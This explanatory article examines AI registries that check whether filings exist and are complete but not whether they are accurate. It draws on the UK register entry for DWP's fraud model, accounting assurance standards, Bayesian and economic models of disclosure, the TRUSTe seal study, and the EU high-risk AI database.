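# AI registries that check filings but not their accuracy

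## What AI registries are and who files in them

An AI registry is a list of AI systems, AI models or the companies that build them. A company or public body fills in a form about itself or its system, and the registry's staff store the form and usually publish some of it. Governments in Europe, China and North America now keep such lists, mostly so that officials and the public can find out which systems exist and who is responsible for them. In many registries, staff check that a form has arrived and is complete, but not whether its answers are true.

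### One entry in the British register

The British government keeps a register of the algorithmic tools that its public bodies use. In December 2025 it published an entry called *Universal Credit Advances Model* from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's welfare benefits. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP states in the entry that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample, and reports "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" on legitimate claimants.

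A reader of the entry can assume that the fraud model exists, because a department has no obvious reason to invent one. The entry also names the head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the person responsible for it.

The claim about performance is harder to use. DWP compared its employees' decisions on requests the model had flagged with their decisions on a random sample, but the entry gives no rate for either group. Three times better could mean 60 frauds per hundred flagged requests and 20 per hundred in the sample, or 3 and 1. Readers cannot work out the rates from the rest of the form either, because DWP withheld seventeen fields under an exemption in freedom of information law, including the model's architecture, its training data and how often the department uses it. Some of this withholding is reasonable, since fraudsters could learn from the details.

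On discrimination, DWP links to its longer fairness assessment from July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). According to the assessment, the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees then rejected the referred requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and was right less often. Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, DWP measured only age, because it had too little data on the others. The department still judged its concerns to be minimal, and two sentences later promised to retrain the model. DWP copied the judgement into the register entry but left out the promise. Elsewhere in the entry, it mentions that it retrains the model when an assessment finds disparities, but not that an assessment had just found some.

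So the entry may contain no false statements and still give readers too favorable an impression. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch describes the same model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Readers cannot tell from the entry alone whether the campaigners or the department are right, and an assessment that covers only one of nine protected characteristics is weak evidence for either.

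A team in central government reviews each record before it goes online. Under the guidance for the register, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the reviewers check that a general reader can follow the language and that the department has completed every field that applies. The guidance describes this review as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". Even so, at least one official reader has given the entry some weight. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into the model and closed its case in August 2026 without further action. Its summary, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), mentions the published entry, which DWP wrote itself, under "assurances gained from other organisations", beside reports from the national auditor and the data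 protection regulator. The IMA also had better evidence, because its staff visited the department and saw classified information about the factors that the model uses.

### The people and systems involved

A filing, such as DWP's form, is any document that an organisation submits or publishes to meet a duty or promise to disclose information. EU law distinguishes two kinds of organisation that may have to file. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. DWP built its model without outside help and runs it, so it would be both if EU law still applied to it. More often, the provider and deployer are different organisations. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm, the firm knows how it trained the system and the bank knows what happened to the customers,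 so neither can fill in the whole form alone.

Who has to file also depends on two other terms. A high-risk AI system is one that a law regulates more strictly because it affects safety, rights or important decisions. The definition differs between laws. The EU's depends largely on what people use the system for, and covers uses in education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, with thresholds that also vary by law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law places some duties on every frontier developer and the heaviest ones on "large" frontier developers.

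### Registration, licences, certificates and incident reports

Registering means telling an authority who you are and what you are making or using. A licence is permission that an authority gives after a review and can refuse or take away. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registries of advanced models, uses medicine and drug manufacturing as examples of licensing, which determines who may do the work before any product reaches the market. The paper distinguishes licences from mandatory standards, which are rules about how to do the work that an authority may enforce only after a product is on sale. A certificate is a third party's finding that a product or organisation meets a stated standard, and it may or may not give access to a market.

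A frontier developer in New York will have to register even if nothing has gone wrong, and will separately have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives examples from the law's definition, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A registry can help officials match an incident to a model already on file, but McKernon and colleagues note that incidents may not be reported to the registry itself.

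In older industries, "registration" can mean very different things. A company that handles food for American consumers registers its name, address, food categories and contact details. A laboratory that handles certain dangerous substances registers under the Federal Select Agent program, in which inspectors confirm what the laboratory has disclosed and officials run background checks on key staff. A buyer who hears only that a company is "registered" does not know which kind of register it is on, or whether an inspector has ever visited.

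### Who fills in the form, and for whom

Some AI registries cover products on the market, and mainly providers file in them. The EU AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems, though the Act's main duties for the listed types of high-risk system now start only on 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). China announced its national algorithm registry in 2021. Providers there must file within ten days of publication if their algorithm generates new content or could sway public opinion, and they must include a self-assessment report. The state is the most important reader of these filings. According to McKernon and colleagues, it designed the registry chiefly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion.

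In inventories of government systems, by contrast, government bodies file records for the public to read. New York City started the first significant one in 2019, and California keeps one for its state agencies. In Britain, central government bodies must file. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) limits this duty to tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that interact directly with the public. Each department names one official to find the tools that qualify and make sure the records are written. The form has a short first part for the general public and a longer second part for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. The recorded tools vary widely. *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the register's front page, lists tools for assessing the risk that offenders will reoffend alongside a mortgage repayment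 calculator, and Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a record for the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast. The Netherlands has a similar register. The Dutch government's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that it held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026 and that 513 organisations had joined by June.

A registry of frontier developers lists companies rather than AI systems. New York opened a portal for one in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027.

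The same companies must also publish documents about their safety practices. These form a registry only in a loose sense, because each developer publishes its own and readers have to gather them. New York and California require the same two documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The first is a framework explaining how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The second is a transparency report on a particular model, in which a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them. The information about outside evaluators is useful to a sceptical reader, although the developer supplies that too.

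Some reports are voluntary. In 2024, for instance, the UK AI Safety Institute, a government research body, was asking AI companies to share data with it, though no law required them to.

### What the registries are for

McKernon and colleagues give reasons for having a registry and propose a design. Every national government would keep a list of frontier models, and developers would register a model before the public could use it. One test for whether a model qualifies is whether its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. They set this threshold to exclude every model released before January 2024.

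The registry would be minimal. It would carry no licensing requirement and no mandatory standards, on the ground that the science of testing AI models was too young to support them, and it would mostly collect information that developers already had. The form would ask for:

- the developer's legal identity and contact details
- how much of the model is open to the public (its weights, training data and code)
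- its size, the computing power used in training, and the amount and type of training data
- a high-level description of its architecture, and general facts about the hardware
- the security measures that protect it
- the method and results of any evaluations that the developer has run
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates too burdensome and yearly ones too slow for the field. For numerical fields, they set margins of error of 10% for the model's size, 5% for the amount of training data, and, for computing power, 10% of "an independent assessment of the value", which assumes that such an assessment exists. For evaluations, developers would report the tests they had chosen to run, and the registry would not require any particular test.

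The proposal relies on fines and on developers' customers to make developers comply. Businesses would have to confirm that any qualifying model they use is registered, and registered models could carry a logo. This check confirms only that an entry exists, so it gives customers some protection against developers that don't register but none against those that file inaccurate information.

How much that matters depends on which of the proposal's four purposes is at issue. One is to have a known party to hold responsible, and a name and address are mostly enough for that. Even if every technical field in DWP's entry were wrong, a claimant's lawyer would still know whom to sue. McKernon and colleagues compare this to company registration, where each company must name an agent who can accept court papers, and they regard the EU database as primarily a contact directory of this sort. But they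 also want officials to use the registry to see which models meet a law's criteria and whether the developers have complied, and officials need trustworthy technical fields to do that.

How much a registry helps government see what is being developed depends almost entirely on whether its entries are accurate. McKernon and colleagues hope that officials will use the entries to forecast what AI will be able to do, based on the observed relation between a model's capabilities and its size, data and computing power. An official who starts from an understated figure will get a bad forecast without knowing it. In this respect a false answer is worse than a blank, because a blank shows the official what is missing.

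The registry is also supposed to give legislators a basis for later rules, for example by sorting models into classes with different duties. This use depends most on accurate filings. If a duty begins at a certain amount of computing power, the figure in the filing determines whether the developer has that duty, and the developer supplies the figure. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, including the wish to escape further regulation. A developer that puts its training run just below the threshold never has to file, so the registry may lack even its name and address.

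The remaining purpose is to build expertise within government. Standard forms give agencies a shared vocabulary, and the proposal would have governments run the registry with little outsourcing so that their own staff learn the subject. Some of this would happen even with poor entries, but staff probably learn more when they have to judge whether an answer is any good. McKernon and colleagues expect descriptions of a model's architecture to be so technical that regulators will struggle to verify them, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

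## What a registry can check, from existence to accuracy

Registry staff can check a filing in several ways, but only some of these checks help show whether its contents are true. Suppose a software firm called Corvane sells a tool that ranks job applicants and has filed an entry for it in a national registry. In the field for bias testing, the firm wrote "Yes, tested for bias in March 2026 on 2,000 applicants, no significant differences found" and linked to a report. An employer considering the tool finds the entry and wonders how much of it to believe.

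### Six levels of checking

The least that staff can do is confirm that a filing arrived, which is an existence check. This can expose a vendor that sells a hiring tool without filing, but only if staff learn about the tool another way, such as from a complaint or an advertisement. Corvane has filed, so it passes.

A completeness check confirms that every required field or document is present. If Corvane had left out the date of the test, the staff (or more likely the web form) would have rejected the filing. Any text in the field is enough, so Corvane passes whether or not it ran a test.

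In an identity check, staff confirm that the filer is who it says it is. They might look up Corvane in the national company register and ask for proof that the person who submitted the form works there. This would catch a prankster filing in Corvane's name, and perhaps a reseller claiming to have built the tool, but it would not show whether the tool is biased.

A consistency check compares a filing with itself or with other records. If Corvane also wrote that it released the current version of the tool in June 2026, three months after the test, it probably tested an older version. Or its sales brochure might mention a test on 1,400 applicants, a different number from the one in the filing. Staff can ask Corvane to explain the contradiction, but they can't tell from it which figure is wrong, and the check won't catch a company that keeps its false statements consistent.

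In a document check, someone reads the report to see whether it supports the claim. Here they would find that Corvane compared only men and women, and that only 90 of the 2,000 applicants were women. With so few women, "no significant differences" could easily mean that the test was too small to find any. Corvane also chose the data and wrote the report, so the staff can't rule out that it tried several samples and reported the most favorable one.

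The last kind of check is an independent test, in which someone with no stake in the result produces or examines the evidence. A tester might submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the year of graduation. If the tool shortlists the younger applicant 40 times in 100 and the older one 25 times, the employer learns something that Corvane's report could not have shown, because Corvane never looked at age. The result holds only for the version of the tool, the groups and the measure of bias that the tester picked. The tester is also less independent if Corvane chose and paid them.

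Verification means testing a claim against evidence that the filer does not control, or that someone independent has examined. An independent test clearly qualifies. A document check qualifies if the staff get their documents from someone other than the filer, such as employers that already use the tool, or if they go through the underlying data themselves, but not if they only read Corvane's summary of its own test.

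These checks apply to individual claims, and a registry can check some claims in an entry much more thoroughly than others. Its staff might verify Corvane's address and never look at the bias field. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "verified" alone which claims in an entry the staff checked.

### Compilation, review and audit

Accountants had the same problem with financial statements, and they solved part of it by giving each level of checking its own name. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes the standards, and its International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes them. The standards are still in use, and the board updated several of them in August 2025 in *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025).

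In a compilation, an accountant helps managers put their own figures into the proper form. Under IFAC's *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)*, the accountant does not have to verify that the figures are accurate or complete, and gives no opinion on them. Accountants may adapt the standard to non-financial information such as greenhouse gas statements, so the comparison with AI filings is reasonable.

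Even so, a compilation involves more than many registries do. The accountant has to understand the business and use that knowledge when reading the finished statements. An accountant who notices something inaccurate or misleading has to ask for a correction, and has to withdraw if the managers refuse. An accountant who had compiled DWP's entry on its fraud model and noticed that the promise to retrain was missing would have had to propose an amendment if the omission made the entry misleading.

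A review gives limited assurance. Assurance is the justified confidence that a check gives a reader in a stated claim. IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012) describes the work as mainly inquiry (asking people who know) and analytical procedures (looking for figures that don't fit with each other or with what the accountant would expect). The accountant also confirms that the financial statements agree with the accounting records, and investigates further if something looks materially wrong. The accountant states the conclusion in negative form, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statements are wrong. A reviewer at Corvane would question the engineers about the bias test and compare the numbers, but would not normally rerun the test.

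ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, says that the questions and analysis in a review may leave too much risk when the organisation is complex, such as a bank or an insurance company. A frontier AI developer is probably closer in complexity to a bank than to a small shop.

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines as "high, but not absolute". The auditor must collect enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, and most of that evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors look for material misstatements, those that could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts.

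| | Compilation | Review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Putting managers' figures into proper form | Questions and analysis | Gathering evidence to test the figures |
| Assurance | None | Limited | Reasonable |
| Report | No opinion | Nothing found to suggest a material error | Opinion on whether the statements are right in all material respects |
| Nearest registry check | Completeness check by someone who knows the subject | Consistency check, with questions to the filer | Document check and independent test |

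The accountants' standards also require attestation, the filer's signed statement that its own filing is true, but don't accept it as a substitute for checking. In a review, the managers must sign statements that they have met their responsibilities and disclosed the relevant facts. If they refuse to sign that they have met those responsibilities, the accountant has to withdraw or decline to give a conclusion. Even when they sign, the accountant still has to do the questioning and analysis that provide assurance, and a registry that only collects signed forms skips that work.

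Accountants judge financial statements against an agreed reporting framework, an advantage that is hard to copy. The framework has rules about matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. No comparable rule defines "tested for bias" in Corvane's entry by specifying which groups to compare, how many applicants to include, and how large a difference counts as bias. Until a registry defines the phrase, an auditor could confirm little more than that Corvane ran some test.

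### Hard cases

Suppose Corvane ran a proper test, but one of its analysts mixed up two columns in a spreadsheet, so that the results for men and women are partly swapped. Everyone at the company believes the entry. It is complete, the report supports it, and the director signed the form honestly. The entry is still inaccurate, because accuracy means agreement between the filing and the facts, whatever the company believes. Under the auditing standard, too, a misstatement can arise from fraud or from error. Only someone who went back to the raw data would be likely to find the mistake.

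An accurate entry can also describe a bad tool. If Corvane truthfully reports that its tool shortlists women at 60% of the rate for men, the entry should pass every check from existence to independent testing. The employer can be confident in the figure but should probably not buy the tool. Similarly, under the auditing standard, a clean opinion does not assure a company's future viability or show that its managers run it well. To keep unsafe systems off its list, a registry would need a safety standard and the power to refuse entries, which would make it closer to a licensing authority.

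An accurate entry can also go out of date. Corvane's entry might be true in March and false in September, after an update changes how the tool ranks people. No check in March could have caught this, even though nobody lied. Accountants limit their responsibility for later changes by dating their review reports. After that date, they have no duty to carry out further procedures, though they must act on certain facts that come to light before the company issues its statements. Registry staff could likewise record which version they checked and when. The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose would still leave an entry out of date for up to six months.

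A filing can also include a link that doesn't support its claim. The link might lead to a missing page, a general statement of Corvane's commitment to fairness, or a good study of a different product. All three pass a completeness check because the field is filled in. Software can find the missing page, but a person has to read the other two and judge, as auditors do with any evidence, whether they are relevant to the claim and reliable.

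### What a listing adds to a reader's confidence

All of this matters to the employer because of what they can infer from finding Corvane on the list. The argument that a weakly checked listing is worth very little runs as follows:

1. Before looking at the registry, the employer has some degree of confidence that a claim like Corvane's is true.
2. Finding the claim on the list should raise that confidence only if false claims are less likely than true ones to get onto the list.
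3. A completeness check lets nearly all filings through, true or false, because anybody can fill in a field.
4. So finding the claim on a list with only a completeness check should leave the employer's confidence almost unchanged.

The step about false claims follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 70% of filers make accurate claims, the odds that a given filing is accurate are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Write A for an accurate filing, I for an inaccurate one and L for getting listed. Then

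P(A | L) / P(I | L) = [P(A) / P(I)] × [P(L | A) / P(L | I)]

The odds that a filing is accurate, after seeing it listed, equal the odds before, multiplied by the rate at which accurate filings pass and divided by the rate at which inaccurate ones pass. If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same, whatever they were before. Milgrom (1981) calls this kind of signal neutral in *Good News and Bad News*.

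Suppose a completeness check passes 98% of accurate filings and 96% of inaccurate ones. The small gap allows for careless firms, which leave more blanks and make more mistakes. The multiplier is 98/96, or about 1.02, and the employer's confidence rises from 70% to about 70.4%. If staff instead make a substantive check that passes 95% of accurate filings and 20% of inaccurate ones, the multiplier is 4.75, the odds rise to about 11.1, and confidence rises to about 91.7%.

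Counting filings gives the same answer. Of 1,000 filings, 700 are accurate and 300 are not. The completeness check lists 686 accurate filings and 288 inaccurate ones. The substantive check lists 665 accurate filings and 60 inaccurate ones. Nearly all of its benefit comes from keeping 240 inaccurate filings off the list, but it also wrongly rejects 35 accurate ones.

An employer would learn more from a failed completeness check than from a passed one. The check rejects 14 accurate filings and 12 inaccurate ones, so a rejected filing has only about a 54% chance of being accurate. Registries that publish their entries but not their rejections leave out the more informative result.

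The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 20% of filers were accurate, the same substantive check would raise an employer's confidence to about 54%, a big improvement but still only slightly better than even odds. The 70% used here is an assumption, and for most registries nobody knows the real number.

A registry may well deter firms from lying, because they have to put their claims on a public record under their own names, perhaps under threat of a fine. This would raise the share of filed claims that are accurate, so it belongs in the starting figure. It would give the employer a reason to trust filings in general, but the completeness check would still add almost nothing to that trust.

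### When silence reveals bad news

Economists argue, more optimistically, that companies will reveal the truth of their own accord because buyers will assume the worst of those that don't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Each seller does best to reveal the true number, and even a monopolist can't mislead rational buyers by keeping quiet.

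Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

If this applied to AI registries, an employer could learn a lot even if registry staff checked nothing. A vendor with good bias results would publish them, so the employer could infer from a blank field that the results were bad.

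But both models rule out lying. Milgrom's salesman can conceal data but not misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Grossman assumes that anybody can check the seller's statements afterwards at no cost. His example is the weight of a diamond, which the seller can guarantee and an outsider can measure. He contrasts it with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. Buyers in his model would treat a claim that the seller refused to guarantee as silence.

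"Tested for bias, no significant differences found" is much closer to the doctor example than to the diamond example. If nobody checks, a vendor with bad results can write the same sentence as everyone else instead of leaving the field blank. A blank field is then also weaker evidence of bad results. DWP left fields empty because it was worried about helping fraudsters, a believable reason unrelated to poor results.

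The argument may not hold with partial checking either. In a second version of his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. Similarly, if a form had one box for test results, a vendor that had run twelve bias tests could truthfully enter the best result. A reader who knew about all twelve could allow for this, but usually only the vendor knows how many there were. Milgrom mentions that the buyer may be unable to verify how much data the seller has, but he doesn't explore this possibility. He also grants that his assumption about verification "takes an extreme form".

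Economists call claims cheap talk when they are free to make and nobody can check them. The classic model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender reveals only a rough category in which the truth lies, and how much the receiver can learn depends on how similar their interests are.

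Suppose every hiring tool has a fairness score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. An official wants to estimate the score correctly, and the vendor wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each is worse off the further the estimate is from the one they want. The official can't trust an exact score, because the vendor would inflate it. But the official can still learn something if vendors report only "low" for scores below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The official's best estimate is then 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A vendor whose score is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Vendors with lower scores prefer "low" and vendors with higher scores prefer "high", so none gains by switching. If vendors want an estimate that is 0.25 or more too high, the official learns nothing from their reports.

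A vendor competing for customers usually wants to be rated as highly as possible whatever the truth, so the model gives little reason to expect useful claims from it. People seem a bit more honest than this. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, senders passed on less information when their interests differed from the receivers', but they still revealed more than the theory implied. So unchecked claims in a registry probably carry some information, though a sales department may not be as forthcoming as the people in an experiment.

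### The TRUSTe privacy seals

Weak checking can make a listing harmful, rather than just uninformative, if the less trustworthy filers are keener to get listed. Something like this seems to have happened with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites to display. It charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't. Edelman looked up about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider, in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address into every form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Neither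 TRUSTe nor ordinary visitors had most of this information.

Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a seal therefore multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45. A visitor who knew this should have become less confident in a site with a seal, going from 97.5% to 94.6%. When a certificate is easy to get, those with something to hide may want it most, which economists call adverse selection. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address that Edelman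 gave it received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither point answers the finding, because a strict check that refuses 12% of good applicants and 12% of bad ones doesn't help visitors tell them apart. If TRUSTe did refuse bad sites more often than good ones, then bad sites must have made up a larger share of applicants than of certified sites. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reported that TRUSTe also called the method faulty and said that many of the worst offenders were no longer on its list. The departures would be to its credit, although Edelman cites only two revoked certificates in TRUSTe's first ten years, and none as a result of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

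A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to whether a site was safe to use, but not that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. Edelman thinks most visitors took the seal to mean that a site was safe. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

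The seal seems to have started well. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. (This figure covers all members, while the 5.4% covers only popular sites.) Edelman had no old safety data and applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, so the trend depends on his assumption that sites don't change much. He argues that reputable companies founded the scheme and gave it a good name, and that worse sites then joined to benefit from that name while users were slow to notice.

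Unlike TRUSTe, most government AI registries are compulsory, so a developer's presence on one is weaker evidence of how much it wanted to be listed. The comparison fits best for voluntary registries and for compulsory ones where developers decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

Edelman also looked at a stricter competitor, the BBBOnLine privacy seal. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and its staff evaluated applicants in detail. Only 3 of the 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. The difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate slightly favoured uncertified sites. The evidence that stricter checking worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that lax checking failed. BBBOnLine had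 issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

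## Self-classification in the EU database of high-risk AI systems

Registration in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems is compulsory, but each provider decides whether its system is high-risk and writes its own entry. A provider can also claim an exemption, and since July 2026 it no longer has to explain in the database why its system qualifies. National authorities can overrule the provider later, but nobody has to check an entry when it is submitted.

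### Who decides that a system is high-risk

The database covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the justice system and elections. It does not cover AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as lifts and many medical devices.

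The provider determines whether its own system is on the list. It starts from the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Suppose Corvane sells its tool for ranking job applicants in the EU. If it markets the tool to recruiters, the tool falls under employment. If it described the same software as a general product for sorting documents, it might conclude that the list doesn't apply. It would then file nothing, and an official reading the database would not know that the question had come up. Corvane would have limited room to do this, because a system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's sales material, and an advertisement aimed at recruiters would show that the tool was meant for hiring.

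A provider whose system is on the list can still decide that it isn't high-risk. Article 6 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online with the other articles, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. The exemption applies if a system meets any one of four conditions:

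- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document
- it detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
- it prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

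The examples come from the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles. Each condition depends on what the system "is intended to" do, and the provider again states that intention.

The exemption's one firm limit is that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means, roughly, using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. Corvane's tool almost certainly does this, so Corvane could not claim the exemption even if a recruiter made every final decision. But Corvane itself decides, at least at first, whether its tool profiles people.

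Other cases are harder to classify. A program that highlights relevant passages in a job application might be doing preparatory work, or might be steering the recruiter towards some applicants. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline, and its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still open for public comment in July.

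A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market. It must also register the system and show the assessment to any national authority that asks.

### What goes into an entry

Article 49 requires providers to register themselves and their system before they sell it or put it into service. Under Article 71, the data is entered by the provider or its authorised representative, someone in the EU who acts on its behalf. Public bodies that use a high-risk system must then select it in the database and register their use. Private companies don't have to, so if a city council and a supermarket chain both bought Corvane's tool, only the council would appear as a user. The Act also forbids public bodies to use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database, so in effect each public buyer checks that an entry exists.

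Annex VIII sets out the form, which has a separate section for each kind of filer. Some entries go into a restricted part of the database and use a shorter form.

| | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Section A: provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, system name, purpose, data used and operating logic, status, countries, certificate (if there is one), declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contact details, system name, purpose, status, countries |
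| Section B: provider claiming the exemption | Contact details, system name, purpose, exemption condition, status | Contact details, system name, purpose, status |
| Section C: public body using a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

The restricted part covers systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems for those purposes. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it, and they get less information than the public gets about other systems. For example, if a company sells software to the police and claims the exemption, its entry does not include the condition it relies on.

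The database has no field for test results. The closest thing is the instructions for use, in which the Act requires providers to state how accurate the system is. The public bodies' summaries may be more informative, since they concern how the system's use affects people. But each body summarises its own assessment and may leave out the unfavorable parts, as DWP did in the British register.

### Declarations and certificates

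A provider of a high-risk system attaches an EU declaration of conformity to its entry. The declaration is an attestation, the provider's own signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, and no EU body approves it. A certificate comes from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider uploads a certificate only where the law requires that kind of assessment.

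Article 43 of the Act has providers in seven of Annex III's eight areas, from critical infrastructure to the justice system, follow a procedure known as internal control, which involves no outside party. The provider compares its quality management system and technical documentation with the requirements, confirms that it developed the system accordingly, and signs the declaration. An employer who opens Corvane's entry would therefore find an official-looking document based on Corvane's assessment of itself.

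The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms in a recital that biometric systems are the exception. Their providers can still use internal control if they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards. They need a notified body if the standards don't exist or if they have applied only parts of them. The standards are late, so some of the first biometric providers may have to use a notified body. Police forces and border agencies are likely to be among the main buyers of these systems, but the restricted entries leave out the notified body's certificate.

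If an Annex III system is also part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve an outside assessor.

### The Commission's role

Article 71 makes the Commission the "controller" of the database. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. This role doesn't make the Commission responsible for the accuracy of Corvane's description of its tool. The Commission must also set up and maintain the database, make the public part easy to navigate, and give filers technical and administrative support.

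The registration provisions don't require the Commission to check entries, and the 2026 amendments added no such duty. Even the accountants' standard for compilations requires more. A Commission employee who noticed that Corvane's entry contradicted its website could tell a national authority, but the registration rules don't oblige anyone to do so.

### What the 2026 amendments removed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register exempted systems, to reduce the burden on companies whose systems do only minor tasks in high-risk areas. Industry mostly welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators criticised it as a possible enforcement loophole. Their worry was reasonable, because a provider would have exempted itself in a document kept in its own files, and an authority would have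 had to find out that the system existed before it could question the decision.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the legislators rejected the proposal. Although the European Parliament and Council call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in a recital, they shortened the form by deleting two of the nine fields in Section B: a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers its system not to be high-risk, and the list of EU countries where the system is available.

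Suppose Corvane also sells the program that highlights passages in job applications, and claims that it does only preparatory work. On the old form, Corvane would have had to give a reason, such as that the program gives no scores and recruiters still read every application in full. A former recruiter who knew that colleagues opened only the applications with the most highlights could have seen that this was false and complained. On the new form, Corvane ticks "preparatory task" and describes the program's purpose. The recruiter might still object to the description, but has much less to contradict.

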